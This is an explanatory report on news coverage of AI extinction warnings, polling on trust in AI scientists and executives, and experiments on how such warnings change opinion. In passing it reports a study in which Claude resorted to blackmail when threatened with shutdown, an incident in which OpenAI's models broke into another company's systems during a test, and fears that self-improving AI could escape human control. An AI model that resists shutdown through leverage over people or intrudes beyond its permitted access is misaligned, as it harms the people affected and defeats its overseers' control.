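Articles were much more favourable when they quoted only the developers. But the choice of sources may not have caused the difference, because an article's subject could determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest looks for critics. Journalists could also be critical without quoting outside critics. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the technology emphasised its drawbacks, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

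Only a few of the 208 newspaper articles mentioned extinction, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Their main complaint was that AI did not work well enough. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and disappointment with it was more common than extravagant praise.

No equally detailed counts of sources exist for the years since. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, sentences about AI more often reported statements and mentioned leaders, which suggests a bigger role for executives, politicians and experts. They also cite earlier work which found that ten people received 70% of the attention that American and British news paid to AI scholars. If coverage is still this concentrated, readers could easily mistake the views of a few well-known scientists for those of the field.

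João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied who appears in AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling for power over the technology, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons. All three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI outright. This framing could also weaken the warnings, because a reader who believes that nobody can stop AI may accept that it is dangerous and still see no point in a pause.

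### Is the press too trusting or too alarmist?

Critics accuse journalists both of repeating what AI companies tell them and of frightening the public with stories about extinction. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues that most coverage follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value. He accepts that some reporting is sensational.

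His strongest numbers come from his institute's 2018 study of British news. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers likewise found few critical voices. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that most reported largely positive coverage that emphasized economics.

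The table of sources from Vicsek and colleagues supports Nielsen's charge, since companies were the most common source and the articles that relied on developers alone were the most favourable. But only a quarter of the articles relied on developers alone, and the three newspapers often criticised AI hype. Nielsen notes that most of his evidence is older than the boom in chatbots. The charge is well supported for the years up to 2022. After that, articles about danger became more common, and nobody has shown how often journalists checked what companies told them.

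By contrast, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies media coverage of technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that news outlets favour extreme predictions because fear attracts readers. She cites a June 2023 *TIME* cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a study of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% of which were about positive uses of AI.

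The 27-country study is evidence against Weiss-Blatt's claim of a panic, because so few articles mentioned existential risk. So is the finding that North American outlets treated AI more gently than other subjects. But content analysts count every article once, however many people read it. Weiss-Blatt quotes a *Guardian* journalist who said that a piece on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on the best ones. That is only one pair of articles, but if the pattern is general, extinction takes up a much larger share of what people read than of what newspapers print.

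A deeper problem with the word "inflate" is that it implies some amount of coverage would be right. Counting articles can't establish that amount, because people disagree about the danger itself. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the future, the median answer researchers gave AI Impacts, could reasonably find 7% of the articles on AI's harms too few, while someone who thinks the idea is science fiction would find that too many.

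Weiss-Blatt also says that journalists hide who promotes the warnings, a criticism that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. She traces the warnings to effective altruism and to the rationality movement, an overlapping community that grew up around online forums and aims to improve human reasoning. She writes that news reports rarely mention either movement or their biggest funders, the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted former billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. She wants reporters to ask who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work of the people behind it.

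None of the studies described here reports how often articles name a speaker's funders or affiliations, so the claim remains untested. Researchers could easily test it by checking a sample of articles that quote someone on extinction. A fair test would also include people who play down the danger, since many of them have money at stake too.

Some outside money goes directly to reporters. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists, gives them $50,000 and places them for nine months at outlets such as *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*. The organisers expect that AI may soon match people at nearly all mental tasks, but they say that no single group holds all the important perspectives and that they want reporters to ask tough questions. Readers may well want to know about this support, although it doesn't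 show that the resulting articles are biased.

Since 2023, both charges have often applied to the same article. When the head of an AI company says that his product could end civilisation, a reporter who simply passes this on is both repeating a company claim and spreading fear of extinction. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) treats such warnings as advertising. Vicsek and colleagues' coding scheme would miss this because it treats statements about drawbacks as the opposite of promotion. That was reasonable in 2021, when people with a stake in an AI product mostly praised it.

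### Coverage in autumn 2026

A search in early December 2026 found no content analysis of how the press covered Jacob Coxon's resignation or the September slowdown call, so the evidence so far consists of view counts and critics' opinions. Piper and Pearman published their study in October, but the articles they analyzed stop two years earlier. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research on AI in public discussion is still a small field, and coding articles takes time.

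The critics repeated older charges. On 24 September, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) complained that the press had spent weeks falsely telling people that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He blamed the technology industry for talking journalists into it. In November, in *The Media Is Failing Us*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objected that major outlets kept giving a platform to Coxon, Bostrom and others without explaining the movement they belong to. Torres knows that movement well after ten years in it, but is a declared opponent and hardly a neutral guide. Linehan (2026), in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers without enough answers. These writers may be right about the articles they read, but none of them measured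 how typical those articles were.

Judging by view counts, Coxon reached far more people than earlier insiders had. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 100 million views of Coxon's post with those of posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. The warnings were much alike, so their content is unlikely to explain the difference.

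Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon found a readier audience because Americans had turned against new data centres earlier that year. He also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described as an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it more. This can happen as easily to true claims as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. It also doesn't measure news coverage, because a view on X records only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and the platform's software strongly influences who sees it.

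### From coverage to readers

Most studies of news content rest on the idea that coverage affects what the public considers important. This effect is called agenda-setting, and the classic evidence for it comes from the American presidential election of 1968. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the answers with how much newspapers, magazines and television covered each issue. The two rankings were almost identical. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the media may have little influence on people's opinions but a great deal on which issues they think about.

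If this holds for AI, heavy coverage of the warnings would make more people see AI as an important issue, but it would not necessarily make them believe the warnings or trust the people who issue them. A story that ridicules Coxon would put AI on the agenda just as a sympathetic one would.

A match between coverage and concern doesn't show which came first. Editors follow their readers' interests, partly because they can see which stories people open, and both editors and readers respond to events. In the data from Ryazanov and colleagues, the number of articles about AI rose in much the same pattern as Google searches for the subject. The articles may have prompted the searches, people's curiosity may have prompted the articles, or ChatGPT, which anyone could try for free, may have caused both. The researchers say they don't establish what caused the changes they found.

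Counting articles also doesn't show how readers interpreted them. Vicsek and colleagues point out that people rarely just adopt a news story's frame, and that their response depends on factors such as education, values and experience of the subject. An engineer who uses AI every day and a retired teacher who never has may draw opposite conclusions from the same report. News coverage influences officials, but they and the companies also influence the coverage by supplying much of it through briefings and press releases.

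To show that a story changes minds, researchers have to control who reads it, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different texts. Even then, the result may depend on whether readers trust the person quoted.

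## Trust in AI scientists and in company leaders

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI is likely to escape human control, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who say it might. Americans seem to doubt these people's motives more than their knowledge, although pollsters have asked much more about AI scientists and companies in general than about the warnings.

### Competence, honesty and good will

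People judge a speaker's credibility by how competent, honest and well-meaning the speaker seems, much the same division that Aristotle made in the *Rhetoric*. A speaker's financial interests can damage each of these judgements in a different way.

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished between knowledge bias and reporting bias. In knowledge bias, a speaker's situation distorts what he believes. For example, an engineer whose colleagues all expect superhuman AI within two years may come to expect it too, and say so honestly. In reporting bias, a speaker knows better but says what suits him. A speaker with neither bias may still lack good will. The head of an AI company could be right about the danger and say what he thinks, but still recommend rules that mainly hurt his competitors.

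Speakers can also be more believable when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people read a convicted criminal's views on the powers of the courts. He was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, from which he had nothing to gain, than when he argued for weaker ones.

It is harder to say what the head of an AI company gains by calling AI dangerous. A drug maker who says his pills are dangerous will lose sales. An AI company may lose customers too, but it may also impress investors and win rules that hold back smaller competitors. Listeners will take the warning as a damaging admission if they think mainly of the lost customers, and as marketing if they think of the investors.

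### How Americans rate AI scientists

The most detailed evidence on scientists comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a probability sample of US adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate science. In February 2024, 1,555 people answered the same questions about AI science and science in general, as did 1,716 people in February 2025.

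Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects its own errors and benefits people. The table paraphrases the statements so that a higher score is always more favourable.

| Statement | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
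|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| They are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| They share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| They do not feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| They avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| They do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| They are unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| They overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
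| Their work benefits the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Their work benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Someone takes responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Safeguards prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

The top three rows roughly match the three judgements of credibility. AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.26 points on competence, but by 0.59 on trustworthiness and 0.52 on shared values. Chance alone could move each average by only about 0.07 points. Still, AI scientists' trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so the average respondent was undecided about them rather than distrustful.

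AI scientists' lowest score in both years was for unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues say explains why AI scientists did worse overall. The scores only partly support this explanation. The gap between AI and climate scientists was largest for unintended consequences, at 0.66 points, but the gaps for trustworthiness and shared values were almost as large. In the 2025 comparison with scientists in general, the gap was larger for trustworthiness than for unintended consequences.

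A low score for prudence also doesn't mean people reject the warnings. Someone who believes Geoffrey Hinton when he says AI could end in disaster has good reason to think AI scientists are causing harm they did not intend. The questions treated AI science as a single field, so respondents could not score the people who build the systems separately from those who want to stop them.

Many respondents probably had only a vague idea of whom they were rating. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Americans often can't name a living scientist, and they learn about scientists mainly from the news, films and television. By February 2025 more people were familiar with AI from using chatbots, but the overall score for AI scientists had not changed significantly in a year.

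Political ideology made less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists or scientists in general. The study measured ideology, which is related to party but not identical to it. Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did, but the gap was 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. The gap for AI scientists had been 0.48 a year earlier. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in scores for climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists.

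The news outlets people followed also mattered less for views of AI than for views of climate science. Together with ideology, they explained 49% of the variation in views of climate science but about 7% for AI in 2025. People who followed Fox News more gave climate scientists lower scores, but watching Fox was not significantly linked to views of AI scientists in 2025.

These results may mean that liberals and conservatives had thought about AI scientists and reached similar conclusions. Or many people may not have thought much about AI scientists, in which case their answers would be partly guesswork and nothing would predict them well. In that case, parties could still divide them, because they have no firm opinions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter says AI has not become politicised in the United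 States, "at least not yet". He was describing data from February 2025, well before President Trump and the heads of AI companies began arguing in public about a slowdown.

A newer survey, by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, covered 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, report that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, much as they did in 2022. Few surveys on AI include a question about good will like this one. The report doesn't give the percentages or show which party trusts scientists more.

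Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, about 49% and 47%, thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Almost 70% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 52% expected valuable ones. The worry about unintended harm also stands out in the Annenberg data.

Eom and colleagues also grouped people by how much authority they give science, meaning how much they trust it as a source of knowledge, want scientists involved in public decisions, and expect science to benefit society. Support for AI research rose from 50% in the group that gave science the least authority to 75% in the group that gave it the most. But the share who saw AI as very or extremely risky for society barely differed, at 53% and 48%. Trust in science doesn't seem to make people much more or less afraid of AI. One possible reason is that scientists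 are prominent both in building AI and in warning about it.

### Company leaders and businesses

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies much less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some, and 3% had a lot. The poll came out less than three weeks after the September 2026 slowdown call. Even if calling for a slowdown won the leaders some trust, most adults still had little or none.

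The question didn't specify what people might trust the leaders to do. Someone might have answered "none" because he thinks they exaggerate the danger, hide it, or will put people out of work. We therefore can't infer from the 74% with little or no trust how many people disbelieve the warnings. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even if everyone who trusted the leaders was also worried, they would make up only about a third of the worried group, so at least two thirds of that group had little or no trust in the leaders or gave no opinion.

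Since 2023, Gallup has asked Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023) reported that four in five did not. Trust rose over the next two years, and by 2025, 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some". The share has since fallen to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Young people account for much of the change. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their trust also fell, from 41% to 35%. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it is a weak measure of trust in OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

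Other polls have asked who should be in charge of AI, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). Voters in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

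Yet Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes new ways of governing AI, found that 50% of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI well and only 35% trusted the federal government. People may think of familiar products such as phones and search engines when asked about "technology companies", but of very rich men when asked about "executives". They may also prefer government rules in principle but doubt that the present government can write good ones.

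Survey questions specifically about honesty are rare, and the available ones concern business leaders in general. In an international survey of employees by the communications firm Edelman (2026), between 66% and 70% at every job level worried that business leaders purposely mislead people by saying things they know to be false. Among employees who were not executives, the share had risen by more than ten percentage points since 2021. If people extend this suspicion to the leaders of AI companies, they will tend to doubt those leaders' warnings as well as their reassurances.

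### Which messengers people prefer

Academics tend to do well in surveys that compare whom people trust. Long before the best-known warnings about AI, the research group GovAI (2019) found that Americans placed the most trust in universities and the US military to build it. In an Edelman survey reported by Fortune (2024), 74% of respondents trusted scientists to inform them about innovations, and the same share trusted "peers", compared with 51% for chief executives, 47% for journalists and 45% for government leaders. Tonia Ries of Edelman attributed the scientists' score partly to the belief that they are relatively independent of money and politics.

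The firm later asked about AI in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Its chief executive, Richard Edelman, reports in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom* (2025) that people were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. But he was writing about how employers can persuade their staff to use AI. Although a colleague is a good source on whether a chatbot saves time, they are probably a poor source on whether superhuman AI would obey its makers.

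Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll closest to the subject of the warnings, asked 2,000 US adults that autumn whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

The pollsters also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Among the 15% with the lowest scores, executives and engineers at AI companies were as widely trusted as researchers at universities and nonprofits. Among the 24% with the highest scores, university researchers were the most widely trusted, but a quarter of the group trusted nobody. People who know more about AI seem to be choosier about their sources, although the poll can't show that knowledge is the cause. The Future of Life Institute, which published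 the poll, has an interest in the result because university researchers sign its warnings.

None of these surveys presented people with an actual warning. The consulting firm Engagious came closer in July and August 2026, when liberal and conservative men and women in its focus groups used dials to record their reactions to scripts. The first script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

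For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. These groups found catastrophe plausible, whereas first-round participants had seen it as conjecture. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, and it published no scores or numbers of participants. The result suggests, but does not establish, that an event can persuade people who distrust executives.

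A search in early December 2026 found no poll that compared academics, company heads, former employees and officials as sources of warnings about AI, and none on whether people thought the warnings were sincere. CBS News has asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and the answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers. Nobody seems to have polled people on why the companies call AI dangerous. It is also unknown whether the people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post believed him more readily than they believe his former boss.

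### Are the warnings self-serving?

Without such polls, the argument about motives has mostly been among people who work in AI. In April 2026 Amodei repeated his concern that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", just after Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman leads Anthropic's main competitor and has an obvious interest in making its warnings look like advertising. He had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and five months later he backed the slowdown call. His complaint is better understood as an attack on how a rival talks about danger than as a denial of the danger.

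Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* that hype about danger has badly damaged trust in AI. Much of that hype, he says, came from leading companies trying to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it with nuclear weapons. He thinks companies are tempted to exaggerate because it brings publicity and could help persuade governments to pass laws that hold back competing products, such as models that anyone can download and modify.

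Ng also blames journalists for how they reported an Anthropic study in which the company's chatbot, Claude, resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. He says that skilled researchers had worked hard to leave the model few other options, but that many viewers thought it had blackmailed someone unprompted.

Ng's evidence that the public distrusts AI is good. He cites Edelman's finding that 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, while in China 10% reject it and 54% embrace it. His explanation is much less certain. People have other reasons to dislike AI, and Ng himself mentions artists who fear for their work, students who face a difficult job market and parents worried about chatbots' effects on their children. His figures don't separate the effect of the warnings from that of these concerns. Ng also stands to benefit from public confidence in AI, because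 his company sells AI training.

If the warnings are marketing, they don't seem to have appealed to consumers. Someone who thinks they are marketing could reply that the same claims that put off the general public may impress investors and governments.

People who think the warnings are sincere point to what those making them have given up. Hinton left his position at Google, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before it sold shares to the public. The company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares at the time of the sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, although the shares were surely not divided equally. People who resign usually keep the shares they have already earned, so Coxon may have given up less than the average. But someone in his position had little to gain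 financially from telling the world that his former employer was gambling with people's lives.

Companies can also face political backlash for their warnings. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it told investors that its public positions had "attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it still expected to keep speaking out.

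This evidence has limits too. American companies must disclose serious risks to investors and have good legal reasons to list every one they can think of. Anthropic's disputes with the government also go beyond its warnings and include a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

A warning from the head of an AI company is better evidence of sincere fear if issuing it harms the speaker. Imagine 100 such heads, of whom 50 sincerely fear a catastrophe and 50 don't. Suppose 40 of the sincere ones issue a warning. If warnings harm those who issue them, perhaps only 10 of the others will issue one, so 40 of the 50 warnings, or 80%, are sincere. If warnings bring publicity and friendly regulation, 30 of the others may join in. Then only 40 of 70 warnings, or 57%, are sincere, and a listener learns little from hearing one because half the heads were sincere to begin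 with.

Ng thinks the second case is closer to the truth, while the companies' defenders prefer the first. The answer probably depends on who is speaking. Someone who quits a job to criticise their employer gets few of the commercial benefits that Ng describes, while a chief executive can get all of them. A selfish motive does not make a warning false.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

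Anthropic attracts more of this suspicion than its rivals because it presents itself as the company that takes safety most seriously. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses his company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

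*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the three main charges in the Center's announcement. The Center said that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. It also said that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, in February by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally if necessary, and that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

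The charges concern honesty and good will, and nobody had to take a position on how dangerous AI is to sign, which helps explain the unusual mix of signatories. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised a survey on AI risk as slanted towards doom. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

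Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, said the signatories disagree about almost everything but all see a danger when a company persuades itself that its dominance would benefit everyone. That is an accusation of self-deception, which is closer to knowledge bias than to lying. It is harder to disprove than an accusation of lying, because a sincere person and a self-deceived one will say the same things.

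The signatories also have interests. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of River AI, for example, help run other AI companies. Like the 2023 statement, this one can't show what most experts think.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed, makes nearly the opposite accusation to Ng's. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his online name, So8res (2026), he complains that Amodei avoids stating the danger plainly. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Soares accepts that the leaders of AI companies may feel unable to stop the race, but argues that anyone who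 joins it for that reason has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation.

Anthropic argues that staying out of the race would make things worse. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants Anthropic to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible conduct raises the standard for the others. He repeated this explanation in October. Someone had leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately to lawmakers, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026)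 describes the exchange.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and controllable, regardless of commercial or political pressure. He argued that the record $81.3 billion raised in the sale made that promise easier to keep.

Legal experts who spoke to NPR were less confident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Each co-founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for a few months of extra testing. If a delay hurt the share price, investors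 would also have a reason to press for an early release.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands that required considerable sacrifice, but finds some of its other conduct deeply disappointing. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. People who agree on everything Anthropic has done can therefore disagree about whether to trust it, if some compare it with its competitors and others with what they believe the danger from AI requires.

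## Experiments on how warnings change opinion

Suppose a pollster finds that people who have heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation are more worried about AI than people who haven't. The news may have worried them, or they may have been worried already, since worried people probably follow AI news more closely and so were more likely to hear about it. A randomised experiment can separate these explanations, but a poll can't, however large its sample.

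### What random assignment and preregistration add

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants either to read the warning or to join a control group that reads nothing or something else. If there are enough participants, the groups will be about equally worried, educated and conservative at the start, and alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning probably caused the difference. This works even if the participants aren't a perfect cross-section of the country. An experiment on volunteers can show that a warning changed those volunteers' minds, although other people might react differently.

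The more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely they are to find an apparent effect by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the warning had no effect. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result by luck, and could then report it as the effect they were looking for. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which lets readers compare the plan with the paper.

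Neither method stops participants from guessing what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just read five headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and is then asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, may give the answer that seems expected. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only the people who read the warning get the hint.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

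Soon after the 2023 extinction statement, critics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination and false information. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that some critics wanted to set the subject aside or treat it as a matter for the distant future.

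*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

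Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

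Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how far AI could cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. The table shows how the group that read about extinction differed from the control group. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upwards for the number of tests.

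| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
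| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point and everyone else staying the same. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms.

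Only one result in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Its estimates are precise enough that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants who guessed the researchers' aim could have inflated the rise in concern about extinction, but their guessing is a less plausible explanation for why the experiments didn't find distraction.

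*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants rated each danger separately and could give every one a ten, but editors and parliamentary committees have limited space and time and must choose between subjects. Critics such as the editors of *Nature* were worried about public discussion and government action as well as private opinion, and a survey of individuals can't settle whether extinction crowds out other subjects in the press or in government. Hoes, one of the researchers, is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

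### Fear, hope and a named victim

The tone of a warning also affects what people take from it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that a student who gives her name as Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. All three explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One then focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

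The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". Support for a six-month pause in some AI development also rose most among these readers.

All three articles, however, increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work, which may explain why it raised support at least as much as the frightening one. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the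 risks in the next six months.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so another feature of the text, such as a clearer example, could have caused the difference. The basic finding that a short article raises people's estimate of the danger is more secure, because it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's results.

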